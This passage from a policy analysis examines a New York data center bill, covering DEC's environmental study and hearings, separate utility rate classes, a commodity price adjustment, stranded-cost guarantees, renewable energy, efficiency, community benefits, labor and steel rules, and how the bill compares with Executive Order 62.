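DEC could choose any five of its nine regions for the hearings. The bill does not require one in the Hudson Valley, although The New Pine Plains Herald reports that it does. The STAMP, Lansing, East Fishkill and Lake Mariner projects are in four different regions, and DEC could legally hold all five hearings in the other five. It would have good reason not to, since people who live near those projects are among the most likely to want to comment.

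The new bill requires five hearings, all in person, which suits people who live nearby but not those who would have to travel for hours. DEC could add online hearings. The February bill would have required nine regional hearings, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. DEC planned eight hearings for the cryptocurrency study. The first, held online at midday, drew nearly 50 people, 27 of whom spoke, according to *Finger Lakes residents push back on cryptomining at regional hearing* (2025).

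After the comments and hearings, DEC would issue the final report. The bill does not require DEC to answer the comments or explain why it rejected them.

DEC's record on the cryptocurrency study gives reason to doubt that it would finish this one on time. The 2022 law required that study by 22 November 2023. DEC still had not completed it a month before the law's two-year moratorium expired in November 2024, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). DEC released a draft in May 2025, about two and a half years after the law passed. In October 2025, environmental groups were still urging DEC to finalize it (Reinvent Albany, 2025).

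If the data center bill became law in mid-December 2026 and DEC took as long as it did last time, even the draft would not appear until about June 2029. DEC now has experience with this kind of study, but the new report would cover many more sites and topics, and the bill provides no money for it.

### How a generic environmental impact statement differs

Unlike the cryptocurrency study, the data center report would not be a "generic environmental impact statement", a type of document with a defined role in New York law.

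Under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, state and local agencies must consider environmental effects before they approve, fund or carry out a project. If a project may cause significant harm, the developer or the agency in charge writes an environmental impact statement that examines the likely harm, ways to reduce it and alternatives to the project. The regulations, reproduced in *State Environmental Quality Review* (2026), presume that some projects are likely to cause significant harm, including those that disturb ten acres or put a building of more than 100,000 square feet in a smaller town. Many large data centers would meet one of those tests.

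A generic environmental impact statement does the same for a group of similar projects, a whole area or a government program. It can set conditions that later projects must meet. For example, DEC might study data centers in general and conclude that those with closed-loop cooling and quiet fans would do no significant harm. The review of a later 30 MW project would then depend on how well the statement covered it:

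- If the project met the conditions, it would need no further review under the Act.
- If the statement covered the project adequately but the agency's written findings did not, the agency would amend the findings.
- If the statement did not cover the project adequately but the project would do no significant harm, the agency would issue a short document explaining why, called a negative declaration.
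- If the statement did not cover the project adequately and the project might do significant harm, the agency would need a supplement to the statement.

An agency cannot approve a project that has had an impact statement until it issues written findings. In the findings, the agency must certify that the project avoids or minimizes environmental harm as far as practicable. It can also impose conditions, as long as they are practicable and reasonably related to harm identified in the statement.

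The bill attaches none of these consequences to DEC's report. It does not mention the Act or require any agency to make findings. The omission looks deliberate, because the drafters had two recent models. The February moratorium bill had sections titled "Generic environmental impact statement" and "Issuance of regulations". The 2022 cryptocurrency law ordered a generic statement under Article 8 of the Environmental Conservation Law, which contains the Act, according to a notice from NYS DEC (2024).

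A generic environmental impact statement differs legally from an ordinary report, but it has much the same practical effect if it lists options without setting conditions. DEC noted that its draft statement on cryptocurrency mining could inform reviews of individual sites but not replace them, Arnold & Porter reports. The draft gave the state options ranging from encouraging mines to reuse waste heat to banning them.

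Opponents of data centers might not want a generic statement anyway. It often benefits developers most, because a project that meets the statement's conditions can skip further review. Under the bill, each developer would still have to go through the usual review.

DEC could try to write a report that also counted as a generic statement, perhaps by linking it to regulations the agency planned to adopt. DEC would then have to consult the public on the study's scope, compare alternatives and respond to substantive comments. These steps would make the 18-month deadline harder to meet.

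### What could follow from the recommendations

DEC must recommend laws and regulations "as appropriate" to reduce the harm it identifies, including measures to limit pollution, save water and avoid adding to the burdens on disadvantaged communities. The phrase "as appropriate" lets DEC decide how far its recommendations go. Food & Water Watch (2026), which supports the bill, told Hochul in a July letter that the report "would inform additional rules", which is accurate if it means the report could guide new rules but would not require them.

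DEC could adopt some of its recommendations without new legislation. For example, it could tighten its air and water withdrawal rules for data centers within the limits of existing law. New regulations sometimes need their own environmental review, but DEC could reuse material from the report in that review. Changes beyond its current powers, such as a statewide ban on evaporative cooling, would probably need a new law.

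The report could also affect individual projects before any rules changed. An environmental impact statement can incorporate other documents by reference, so a town reviewing a data center could use DEC's figures to check the developer's. If DEC found that cooling fans were loud a quarter of a mile away, the town could require the developer to study noise at that distance. This would most help towns whose volunteer planning boards cannot afford their own experts.

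DEC's findings on disadvantaged communities could be especially useful to agencies reviewing projects under the Act. Since 12 June 2026, these agencies have had to consider whether a project would cause or increase a disproportionate pollution burden on such a community, according to New York Planning Federation's *Adopted SEQR Amendments to Take Effect on June 12, 2026* (2026). DEC's data on existing pollution would give them a starting point.

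The report could even affect a project that already had an environmental impact statement but was awaiting approval. The agency in charge could, but would not have to, require a supplement if important new information revealed significant harm that the statement missed or examined inadequately.

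## How data centers would pay for electricity and water

Sections 3 to 5 of the bill address how data centers affect other customers' electricity bills. They would require utilities to put large data centers in a separate rate group and charge that group the full cost of serving it, including any rise in market prices that the data centers cause. DEC's study would not have to cover the effect on other customers' bills.

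Unlike the moratorium, these sections have no exemption for existing data centers. A 25 MW center that opened ten years ago would move to the new rates too.

### How one customer's costs reach other bills

New York already makes new customers pay part of what it costs to connect them. The Public Service Commission (PSC)'s *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), which opened its case on large electricity users, describes the existing rules. A utility must supply a building within 100 feet of its lines. If the building is farther away, the PSC can make the applicant pay for materials and installation. Under the PSC's general approach, which it calls "beneficiary pays", new customers pay for the upgrades that directly benefit them. All customers usually pay, through their rates, for upgrades deeper in the grid that many of them use.

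Suppose a utility with 250,000 customers spends $100 million on a line and substation for a 100 MW data center. The data center pays $30 million up front for the equipment that serves it alone. The utility recovers the other $70 million through rates over 40 years and earns a 7 percent return on the unrecovered balance. In the first year it collects $1.75 million for the equipment and $4.9 million for the return, for a total of $6.65 million before taxes and maintenance.

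Under ordinary rates, the utility pools that $6.65 million with the cost of the older grid. If the data center accounts for a tenth of the utility's demand and pays a tenth of the new cost, the other customers pay about $6 million, or $24 each.

But the data center would also help pay for the older lines and substations it shares with other customers. If those cost $40 million a year, its one-tenth share would take $4 million off the other customers' bills, and they would each pay only $8 more. If the shared equipment costs $100 million a year, they would each save $16. Whether a data center raises its neighbors' bills therefore depends partly on how much new equipment it needs.

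### A separate class for large data centers

The bill would require a separate "service classification" for large data centers at every electric and gas utility, private water company and municipal water system. A service classification is a group of customers who share one set of rates and terms. Under the New York State Senate print, the new class would pay for:

- serving large data centers, including upgrades, operations and administration
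- the return that the utility's investors earn on that service
- the work that DPS, the PSC and local governments do under the new rate rules

The electric and gas classes would also pay the state's cost of running the community benefits program.

In the example, the whole $6.65 million would move to the data center class. The bill is less clear about how much of the older grid the class would pay for, because it assigns the class the costs that the utility incurs "to serve large data centers". If the PSC counted only new equipment, other customers' bills would stay the same as before the data center arrived. If it also counted a tenth of a shared grid costing $40 million, those bills would fall by $4 million in total. The broader reading seems better, since a data center uses old lines as well as new ones, but the PSC would have to work out the share.

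Upgrades that help several customers would cause more disputes. A new line might supply a data center and also reduce outages in a nearby town. The "beneficiary pays" principle could split the cost between them. The bill's test is whether the upgrade is necessary to serve large data centers, so the data center class could owe the full cost even though the town also benefits.

The bill also assigns costs to the class as a whole rather than to the particular data center that caused them. If one center is beside an existing substation and another needs 20 miles of new line, a single average rate would make the first help pay for the second's line. The PSC could avoid this by approving a separate connection charge for each site.

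Another clause requires the new rates to ensure "no increases to surcharges, basic service or other fixed charges" for other customers. This probably bars only increases caused by large data centers, because the clause is about their effects. Read alone, the quoted phrase could freeze the monthly service charge on household bills even if storms raised costs.

In June, New Jersey's legislature passed a bill on data center rates that covers new and existing centers of 50 MW or more, according to Lutz's *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor* (2026). In early July, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law creating a separate rate-setting process for data centers, according to *Governor Hochul* (2026), an Earthjustice press release on readMedia.

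### Charging data centers for higher market prices

Electricity customers pay for the power itself, which the bill calls the "commodity", as well as for building lines. In New York's wholesale market, NYISO accepts the cheapest offers from power plants first, and the last offer it needs sets the price for all of them. A new data center can therefore raise the price that everyone pays, even if it covers the full cost of its own connection.

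The bill would require the PSC, working with NYISO, to create a yearly adjustment so that large data centers pay all the costs of commodity price increases "attributable" to them. The adjustment would cover only increases after the effective date.

Data centers could owe large amounts for raising other customers' electricity prices. Suppose they add 1,000 MW of steady demand and raise the wholesale price by $2 per megawatt-hour. If the state's other customers use 16,000 MW on average, they would pay an extra $32,000 an hour, or about $280 million a year. To cover that, the PSC would have to charge the data centers $32 for every megawatt-hour they use, on top of the market price.

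The charge depends heavily on the $2 estimate, which can't be measured directly because prices also rise when natural gas becomes more expensive, a power plant closes or the weather is unusually hot. The PSC would have to estimate what the price would have been without the data centers. If it decided that they caused only half of the increase, the charge would fall to $16.

Data centers' effect on electricity prices is easiest to estimate for a single auction. PJM's market monitor could rerun the 2024 capacity auction with data centers' demand removed. The effect on New York's energy prices is harder to estimate because those prices change throughout the day and because, over several years, the power plants would also have been different without data centers. Owners might have closed some old plants sooner, which would have pushed prices back up.

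Deciding which data centers caused an increase is also hard. Removing a 25 MW center's demand has the same effect on today's price whether the center opened last month or in 2015. But the older center's demand already existed on the effective date, so its owner could argue that others caused any later increase. A 19 MW center would pay nothing under the adjustment, although it also affects prices.

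If the PSC put the charge on the utility's own power sales, it would miss the many large customers that buy power from independent suppliers and use the utility only for delivery. The PSC could reach them by putting the charge on delivery instead. The bill also does not describe how the money would get back to the customers who paid the higher prices, though a credit on their bills is the obvious method.

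The same adjustment applies to gas and water, but it fits them less well. A data center that burns gas on site has little effect on gas prices, which depend on a much larger market. Most towns have no market price for water. The water adjustment would be most useful where a town buys water from a larger system and pays more as its use grows.

### Equipment for a project that never arrives

Utilities sometimes have to order transformers and begin construction before a customer's building is finished. If the developer then cancels, the equipment is "stranded," meaning that the utility has paid for it but the customer will never use it. In the earlier example, the other customers would have to pay the full $6.65 million in the first year, or about $27 each, and would get no help with the cost of the older grid.

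The risk is growing because many developers have asked for power at once. Requests for more than 8,300 MW entered NYISO's queue in 2025, according to the New York Public Service Commission, which warned that some may be speculative or duplicates.

A separate class does not fully solve this problem. If a utility had three large data center customers and one canceled its project, the bill would leave the other two to pay for the unused substation. If the canceled project was the utility's only one, the class would have no customers left to pay. The utility's investors might have to absorb the loss, though the utility would probably argue that it had spent the money prudently and was entitled to recover it from other customers.

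A financial guarantee is the more direct protection. The bill lets DPS issue regulations requiring a large data center to provide insurance, a guarantee, a surety bond or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. In the example, a $70 million letter of credit would cover the equipment in the utility's rates, and it could shrink as the data center paid its bills.

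A request for service brings a project under the bill, so DPS could require the guarantee before the data center opened, when the risk is greatest.

But DPS would not have to issue any regulations, because the bill uses the word "may". The bill also sets no minimum amount. It lets DPS accept a data center that qualifies as a "self-insurer", which would be weak protection if the owner were a company set up for one site with few other assets. The PSC could reject such arrangements, because the bill lets it specify which terms are unacceptable.

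Regulators in other states have also worked on this problem. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) examines how other states handle the costs of projects that "ultimately do not materialize". The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission found general agreement that utilities and large customers needed guidance on collateral, minimum contract terms and exit fees. A minimum term commits a customer to pay for a set number of years, and a customer that leaves early owes an exit fee.

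New York's bill mentions neither. The PSC could still require them, because the new class must include "additional terms of service" that reduce the risk to other customers.

### Pending rate cases and the 2030 deadline

The bill would enforce the new rates mainly by barring the PSC, after the effective date, from approving a utility's request to change its rates unless the proposal included the data center class and the price adjustment. A utility that needed more revenue would therefore have a strong reason to act quickly, but one that did not could wait until the final deadline of 1 June 2030. A data center that opened in that utility's area in 2029 might pay ordinary rates until then.

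The bill does not mention pending rate cases. It covers changes "requested by" a utility "after the effective date of this section", which most naturally means that requests filed earlier are exempt. If the date instead refers to the PSC's approval, which is a less likely reading, pending cases would also have to comply.

The difference could last for years. New York rate cases usually take about eleven months, and many end in settlements that set rates for three years. If a utility filed in November 2026, the resulting rates could run until late 2030. To meet the June deadline, the PSC would have to add the data center class before those rates expired.

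Settlements also raise a problem, because the utility and the other parties often file new proposed rates months after the case begins. An opponent could argue that a settlement filed after the effective date is a new request. The utility could answer that the settlement is part of its original request, which seems more convincing unless the settlement asks for something quite different.

The wording could also block rate changes unrelated to data centers. A utility's proposal must include a price adjustment that complies with the bill, but the PSC is supposed to create that adjustment, and the bill sets no early deadline for it. Until the PSC acted, no utility could make a fully compliant request, even to recover storm costs or lower its rates.

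The PSC could get around this by adopting a simple interim formula soon after the bill became law. It might also order urgent changes on its own initiative, since the restriction applies only to changes utilities request. A chapter amendment that exempted minor changes would be safer.

### Municipal utilities and Long Island

Some New York villages and cities run their own electric utilities, and several have already dealt with this problem on a small scale. These utilities receive a limited amount of cheap hydropower from the New York Power Authority and have to buy more expensive power when they use it up.

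Suppose a village's residents use 20 MW of hydropower that costs $10 per megawatt-hour. A 20 MW data center opens, and the village buys another 20 MW at $50. If the village averages the two costs, everyone's price triples to $30. If it charges the data center for the extra power, residents still pay $10.

In 2018 the PSC let upstate municipal utilities create special rates for "high density" customers such as data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with protections against the higher power costs of serving them. Attributing those costs is much easier for a municipal utility than in the statewide market, because the utility knows what extra power it bought and why. The bill would require a separate rate class for data centers of 20 MW or more, but utilities could keep their existing rates for smaller ones.

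The change would be bigger for water. The PSC regulates private water companies, but cities and towns ordinarily set their own rates. Under the bill, every municipal water system, even in a village with no prospect of a data center, would have to file a data center class with the PSC, which could approve or modify it. The PSC could reduce the work by publishing a standard version, much as Pennsylvania's commission issued a model set of rates and terms for large electricity customers.

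The bill's main enforcement method, refusing to approve a rate change, may not work on towns that do not need the PSC's approval for their ordinary water rates. Unless the bill implicitly gives the PSC power over all of those rates, enforcement would have to rely on the 2030 deadline and, if necessary, a court order.

The bill also does not make clear whether "municipal water system" includes the public authorities that supply water in some areas. Its section on the environmental study lists water authorities and water boards separately from municipal systems, which suggests they are different. If so, a data center could avoid the special water class by locating where an authority supplies the water.

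A data center's size in megawatts is also a poor indicator of its water use. A 30 MW center with recirculating coolant would be in the special class even if it used little more water than an office building. A 15 MW center that cooled by evaporation could use about 170,000 gallons a day and still pay ordinary rates.

Sections 3 to 5 leave out the Long Island Power Authority, as does the bill's definition of a data center, so most customers on Long Island would not get the protection of a separate electricity class. The authority could still create a class itself.

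### What the PSC is already doing

The PSC opened Case 26-E-0045 on 12 February 2026, almost four months before the Legislature passed the bill. One of its aims is to ensure that data centers "bear the cost they impose on the electric system". The case overlaps with the bill mainly on electricity rates.

| Issue | The bill | Case 26-E-0045 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Data centers of 20 MW or more | Large electricity users, including factories; the PSC will define "large" |
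| Services | Electricity, gas and water | Electricity |
| Cost of serving them | The data center class pays all of it | The PSC will decide, guided by "beneficiary pays" |
| Higher market prices | Yearly adjustment required | The PSC has asked how to prevent cost increases for others |
| Canceled projects | Optional financial guarantees | Long-term contracts and protective charges are possible |
| Grid connections | No new procedure | New rules for studying and managing requests |
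| Timing | New rates in place by 1 June 2030 | Staff proposals due by 12 February 2027; no date for final rules |

Executive Order 62 also directed DPS to consider requiring data centers to make upfront capital contributions and pay into an insurance pool, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A pool would spread the cost of a canceled project across many developers instead of charging it all to the developer who canceled, as a letter of credit would.

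The PSC has not yet decided in this case who will pay for what. On 17 September it issued a draft scope, or list of subjects, for an environmental study of data centers and possible changes to connection and cost rules (*New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026)). It also found that the changes could have significant environmental effects. Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators then asked for 120 days of comments and five hearings, the minimums the bill sets for DEC's study.

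On 4 November, a coalition of 24 groups objected that the draft did not explain which expenses developers would bear or how the state would divide the costs of the existing grid, according to *Who pays for AI?* (2026). The bill is more definite about who would pay for new equipment, but it would still leave the PSC to divide the costs of the existing grid.

DPS held its technical conference on 28 October. According to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), another Earthjustice release, presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040. On 16 November, Earthjustice asked the PSC for a second conference on renewable power. The choice between fossil fuels and renewable power affects rates as well as pollution, because the cost of new supply depends on which plants the state expects developers to build.

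If the bill became law, the PSC could continue the case, but it could not set the threshold for the special rates at 50 MW or leave other customers with part of the cost of serving a large data center. It could still set stricter terms, create rates for smaller centers and treat factories differently. The PSC would also still need the case to decide how utilities should handle speculative requests and when a data center should cut its electricity use to protect the grid, because the bill does not address those questions.

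If Hochul signed the bill in mid-December, DPS staff could have enough time to fit the new requirements into their February proposals. They would have about two months, and the PSC's secretary could give them longer. The price adjustment would be the hardest part to add so late. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul also plans to seek legislation in 2027 on how hyperscale data centers share infrastructure costs. Lawmakers could therefore revise the new rules before most utilities had put them into effect.

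Federal regulators may limit what the bill or the PSC can do. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, ordered NYISO and other grid operators on 18 June to justify their rules for large customers, according to NYISO (2026). FERC has also considered taking authority over how these customers connect to high-voltage lines. If it took that authority, New York could still set the rates that local utilities charge, but FERC could decide who pays for some of the most expensive connections.

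## Energy, community and labor requirements

The special utility rates would start at 20 MW, but some of the bill's other lasting rules would apply to much smaller data centers. A new 6 MW data center would avoid the moratorium but still have to buy renewable electricity, meet state efficiency goals and follow the bill's construction labor rules. From 20 MW, a developer would also have to hold a public hearing and pay for improvements in the host community.

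### Renewable electricity

Section 7 would require every data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more, including existing ones, to get a rising share of its electricity from renewable sources, starting in 2030. Cuddy & Feder mistakenly gives the starting year as 2032.

If a 20 MW data center draws 80 percent of its peak on average, or 16 MW, it uses about 140,000 megawatt-hours a year.

| Years | Renewable share | Renewable electricity needed each year | Left for other sources |
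|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2034 | At least one-third | 47,000 MWh | 93,000 MWh |
| 2035 to 2039 | At least two-thirds | 93,000 MWh | 47,000 MWh |
| 2040 onward | At least 90 percent | 126,000 MWh | 14,000 MWh |

The center could generate this power on site or buy it under contract. An independent verifier would have to confirm the figures every year, in a form the PSC accepts. The bill counts consumption over a year, so a center could apparently buy enough solar power to meet its share and still run on gas at night.

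The bill takes its definition of renewable energy from existing law. The New York State Senate's *Establishment of a renewable energy program* (2023) includes solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal, tidal and wave power, but not nuclear. The definition does not require a power plant to be new, so a data center could contract for power from a decades-old dam, which would leave less hydropower for other customers and add none to the grid.

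The bill also does not address renewable energy credits, as Greenberg Traurig points out. A credit certifies that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the plant's owner can sell the credit separately from the power. If the PSC accepted credits, the 20 MW center would pay about $1.2 million a year from 2030 and $3.2 million from 2040, assuming a price of $25 per credit. Credits from old or distant plants can be much cheaper, so the cost would depend heavily on which ones the PSC allowed.

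The bill is less clear on whether a data center could count the renewable power in its ordinary utility supply. State law already sets a target of 70 percent renewable electricity in 2030 for the state's utilities and other suppliers. If they met it, a center that counted its share would not have to do anything more until 2040. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the first two steps nearly pointless. The bill also refers to what the data center "is procuring", which suggests the center has to arrange the supply itself.

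A separate rule, which also starts at 5 MW, requires data centers to generate renewable energy on site, but only as much as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". The bill does not mention cost, though "practically" probably allows it to be considered.

### Efficiency goals

Section 6 covers all data centers of 1 MW or more. It would give the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA) one year to set "reasonable" efficiency goals for how companies design and run these facilities. NYSERDA would work with the PSC, NYISO and the Climate Action Council, which wrote the state's climate plan.

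The bill does not specify a measure of efficiency. The industry often uses the ratio of a site's total power to the power that reaches its computers. A center that draws 14 MW to run 10 MW of computers has a ratio of 1.4, and a ratio closer to 1 means that cooling and other equipment use a smaller share of the power.

The goals must also "align with the benchmarks" in the state's 2019 climate law. That law mainly limits statewide emissions, so NYSERDA would have to decide how to apply it to a single building. The law originally required cuts of 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050. Amendments that Hochul signed on 26 May effectively dropped the 2030 milestone, according to BCLP's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, and added a target of 60 percent by 2040, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Budget Amends the State’s Climate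 Leadership and Community Protection Act*. The data center bill cites only the 2019 law, but NYSERDA would probably use the amended version, which was already in force when the Legislature passed the bill.

The two compliance periods have an unclear starting point, and some centers qualify for both periods while others qualify for neither. The one-year period covers centers that opened "within one year of" the effective date, so a center that opened three months before that date qualifies for both. A center that opens in 2029 qualifies for neither. It would probably have to comply from its first day, but its owner could argue that the bill never requires it to comply.

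NYSERDA and its partners would also have to review and update the goals every year. The bill does not give operators extra time to adjust to each update.

### The hearing before a permit

The hearing that a developer must hold at least three months before any DEC approval would have to be in person. The 30-day notice to residents must include:

- the time and place of the hearing
- a summary of the project and its exact location
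- projected energy use and effects on the energy system
- projected water use and effects on wastewater
- state and local incentives that the developer has sought or already received

At the hearing, the developer would have to explain how it planned to reduce harm to the community and its environment. It would also pay for the hearing, including the costs of DEC and DPS.

Inside Climate News reports that developers have been very reluctant to reveal their energy and water use, and have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements. The bill does not ban such agreements, but a developer could not use one to leave required figures out of the notice.

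The list does not include noise, air pollution or backup generators, which often matter most to people living nearby. DEC and the PSC could add them when they set requirements for the hearings.

A hearing might cover outdated plans, because the bill sets a minimum time between the hearing and the approval but no maximum, and it does not require a new hearing if the design changes. In Lansing, TeraWulf's cooling plans changed between April and November. Under the bill's wording, a hearing on the April design might have been enough for DEC to approve the later design.

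The hearing rule uses the term "host community" without defining it. DEC would probably use the definition in the community benefits section, which covers only cities, towns and villages. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation is none of these, so its members living beside STAMP would have no right to notice unless they lived in the host town.

DEC could approve a project even if every resident at the hearing opposed it, and this part of the bill does not require DEC or the developer to respond to their comments. A large data center that needed no DEC approval would not need a hearing.

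### Benefits for host communities

Section 8 would require each new large data center, and each existing one that adds at least 20 MW, to fund a program for its host community. A later building of that size at Lake Mariner would therefore trigger the payments even if the construction exemption kept it out of the moratorium.

The money would go to three kinds of work:

- **Homes.** Heat pumps for heating, cooling and hot water, as well as solar panels and batteries.
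- **Local infrastructure.** Broadband, drinking water systems, community-owned renewable energy, transmission lines, and equipment to reduce the data center's noise and pollution.
- **Water protection.** Measures to prevent pollution, shortages and strain on sewers, such as cooling systems that recirculate water.

The PSC would decide how much each developer had to provide for homes and infrastructure. It would consider residents' preferences, the data center's expected electricity and water demand, and the number of utility customers in the community. It would give priority to low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities.

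The bill sets no formula, minimum or maximum for the benefits, although Greenberg Traurig describes them as "formula-driven". If the PSC required $1 for every megawatt-hour, the 20 MW center above would contribute about $140,000 a year, enough for nine heat pumps at $15,000 each. At $10, it would contribute $1.4 million, enough for 93. The PSC could require a single payment instead of annual ones.

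The infrastructure list includes noise and pollution controls for the data center itself, so a developer might ask for credit for fan silencers that the town would have required anyway. The list also includes transmission lines, which might mainly serve the data center. The PSC could refuse credit for such work, but the bill does not require it to.

The water rule is stricter because it requires the data center to fund "all appropriate measures necessary to fully prevent" the harm to local water, except where the special water rates already address it. The PSC would consult DEC and the Environmental Facilities Corporation before deciding which measures were appropriate. Recirculating cooling saves water but can use more electricity than evaporative cooling, so the water rule could make the efficiency goals harder to meet.

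The developer would also have to hold at least one hearing on the program. The bill does not make clear whether the hearing required for a DEC permit could also meet this requirement.

Section 9 requires the Long Island Power Authority to set up a program with the same objectives, run "in the same manner". The section sets no separate deadline and leaves unclear whether the authority or the PSC would decide how much developers pay.

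### Wages, apprentices and steel

Section 10 would apply to the construction of data centers with a peak demand capacity of 5 MW or more and to expansions that bring a smaller center up to that size. In a New York State Assembly (2026) newsletter, Assemblymember Anna Kelles writes that the labor rules do not seem to come directly from any of the five bills the Legislature combined. Much of the rules' wording matches the New York State Senate's *Wage requirements for certain climate risk-related and energy transition projects* (2025), a law that covers construction receiving money from state climate funds.

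Contractors would have to pay the prevailing wage, which is the minimum rate the law sets for each trade on public construction. The rate varies by area and includes fringe benefits, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *The Bureau of Public Work*. If the rate for electricians were $50 an hour plus $30 in benefits, a contractor would owe $80 for each hour of an electrician's work. Nonunion contractors could do the work if they paid these rates, although Cuddy & Feder equates the requirement with "union labor".

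Prevailing wage rules normally apply to private projects only if public money covers at least 30 percent of construction costs, under the law reproduced in Justia's *Prevailing Wage Requirements Applicable to Construction Projects Performed Under Private Contract* (2021). The $1.46 billion in tax breaks that Stream requested for its project at STAMP equals about 7.5 percent of the total cost. The tax breaks could be a larger share of construction costs, since the total may include servers. The existing rule still might not cover the project, but the bill would, regardless of the share of public money.

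Projects with a project labor agreement would be exempt only from the wage rule for construction workers, so the apprenticeship and steel rules would still apply. Under such an agreement, the owner or developer and construction unions settle the terms of work before anyone is hired, and every contractor on the project has to sign it.

Owners would have to require apprenticeships, or other training in industries without apprenticeship programs. The bill does not set a minimum number of apprentices or hours. It also extends prevailing wages to "building service work" on covered projects. This category normally includes cleaners and guards. It is unclear whether the wage requirement would last for the life of the data center or only during construction.

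All manufacturing of the iron and steel used in construction, from melting to coating, would have to take place in the United States. The rule is broader than the Business Council's summary, which mentions only structural steel, and could cover pipes and perhaps the steel inside transformers.

New York already applies nearly the same rule to some renewable energy projects. But the New York State Senate's *Requirements for certain renewable energy systems* (2025) lets the agency in charge waive that rule if American steel is unavailable or unreasonably expensive. Kelles says the data center rule has "limited exceptions under existing law", but the bill contains no waiver and does not refer to the one for renewable energy projects.

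The steel rule may also be open to a constitutional challenge. States have considerable freedom to favor American goods when they spend their own money, but less when they tell private companies what to buy.

### What happens if a company does not comply

The bill sets clear consequences for skipping the permit hearing and underpaying workers, but not for breaking most of the other rules.

| Requirement | Applies from | Consequence stated in the bill |
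|---|---|---|
| Efficiency goals | 1 MW | None |
| Renewable electricity, including on-site generation | 5 MW | None, though owners must have their figures verified every year |
| Prevailing wages | 5 MW | Back pay, penalties and possible stop-work orders |
| Apprenticeships and American steel | 5 MW | State orders, but financial penalties depend on unpaid wages |
| Hearing before a DEC approval | 20 MW | DEC may not issue the approval |
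| Community benefits | 20 MW | None, though owners must submit audited reports every year |

The hearing rule is the easiest to enforce because a developer who skips the hearing gets no permit. To enforce its wage requirements, the bill relies on section 220-b of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Amounts due for wages and supplements may be withheld*, 2024). The state labor commissioner, or the comptroller for projects with a New York City permit, could order back pay with interest and a penalty of up to 25 percent of the amount due. Two findings of willful underpayment within six years would normally bar a contractor from public work for five years.

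Those remedies fit the steel rule poorly, because a developer who used foreign beams but paid full wages would owe no back pay on which to base the penalty. Officials might instead try to stop work on the site. Justia's *Stop-Work Orders* (2020) allows such orders for substantial violations of the part of the Labor Law to which the bill would add its labor rules.

Enforcement of the renewable energy rule is even weaker. The PSC could reject a data center's figures, but the bill does not authorize a fine or let the PSC cut off the center's power. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, but that would be slow. Large companies might comply anyway because of concerns about lenders, customers and future permits, but under the bill a company has less reason to comply if breaking the rule is cheaper.

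### Are the mandates unworkable?

The Business Council says the bill contains "unworkable mandates." Its more specific complaints are about renewable energy, efficiency and wages. However, its memo accepts that new state rules for large electricity users could include community benefit agreements and financial guarantees.

The bill requires only as much on-site generation as is feasible, and a data center could buy the rest of its renewable share from elsewhere. The Council estimates that a 20 MW center could need more than 500 acres of solar panels, which is correct if the panels supply all of its power. At the Council's figures of 15 percent average output and at least four acres per megawatt, a steady 20 MW would take about 133 MW of panels on 533 acres. Five acres of panels over roofs and parking would provide about 1 MW at peak and 1,300 megawatt-hours a year, less than 1 percent of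 what the center in the earlier example uses.

The Council's objection about nuclear power is stronger. State law calls for a zero-emission electricity system by 2040 and allows nuclear plants to be part of it. Under the bill, nuclear power could supply up to two-thirds of a data center's electricity until 2034, one-third until 2039, and 10 percent from 2040. At that point, a center that ran entirely on nuclear power would be consistent with the state's target but violate the bill, while one that used gas instead of nuclear power for that 10 percent would comply.

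The Council is also right that the efficiency "goals" are requirements, because the bill gives existing operators two years "to comply". The Council warns of expensive retrofits and argues that reusing waste heat is practical only for the largest centers near buildings that need heat. Kelles says the bill encourages reuse "whenever feasible". Those words are not in the efficiency section, but NYSERDA could reach the same result by setting a heat goal only for centers with a suitable customer nearby. The bill has no hardship exemption, so the risk is greater for an old 2 MW center that would have to replace its cooling system to meet the general goals.

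The Council is wrong that the bill would be the first to apply wage mandates to private projects without state or local economic development aid. Since September 2023, utility contractors have had to pay prevailing wages for work that needs a street permit, whether the project is private or public, according to Cohen Seglias' *New York State Expands Prevailing Wage Requirements*. The New York State Senate's *Wage requirements for certain renewable energy systems* (2026) also covers major transmission lines, whether or not they receive public funding. Still, those laws mostly concern utilities and energy projects, and extending them to ordinary private data centers would be a significant change. The extra cost would be small for developers who already planned to hire union workers and larger for others.

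Supporters argue that clean power is practical. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* describes renewable energy with storage as faster, cheaper and far less polluting for host communities than new fossil fuel plants. That is a reasonable case for choosing renewables when new supply is needed, but developers might still not find enough by each deadline. The bill also does not require storage, so a data center could comply without the combination Earthjustice recommends.

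The PSC can suspend or change the state's existing renewable energy program if, after a hearing, it finds that the program threatens safe and adequate electric service. The bill gives it no similar power over the data center requirements. A chapter amendment could add that power and count nuclear electricity toward the 2040 share. These changes would address the Council's strongest objections without removing the requirements for 2030 and 2035.

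## How the bill compares with the governor's order and other moratorium proposals

New York has had a pause on some data center permits since 14 July 2026, when Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The bill would add a second pause that also applies to smaller data centers and stops more kinds of permits. Unlike the order, the bill would set lasting rules on rates, energy, communities and labor. But the order is stricter in that it has no exemption for projects already under construction and no fixed end date.

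### Which data centers the order covers

The governor's order requires DEC to hold certain applications "in abeyance", which means setting them aside without deciding them. It applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, so it covers a center that normally draws 40 MW but could draw 55 MW. The bill uses the term "peak demand" without defining it, so it is less clear whether the bill counts unused capacity.

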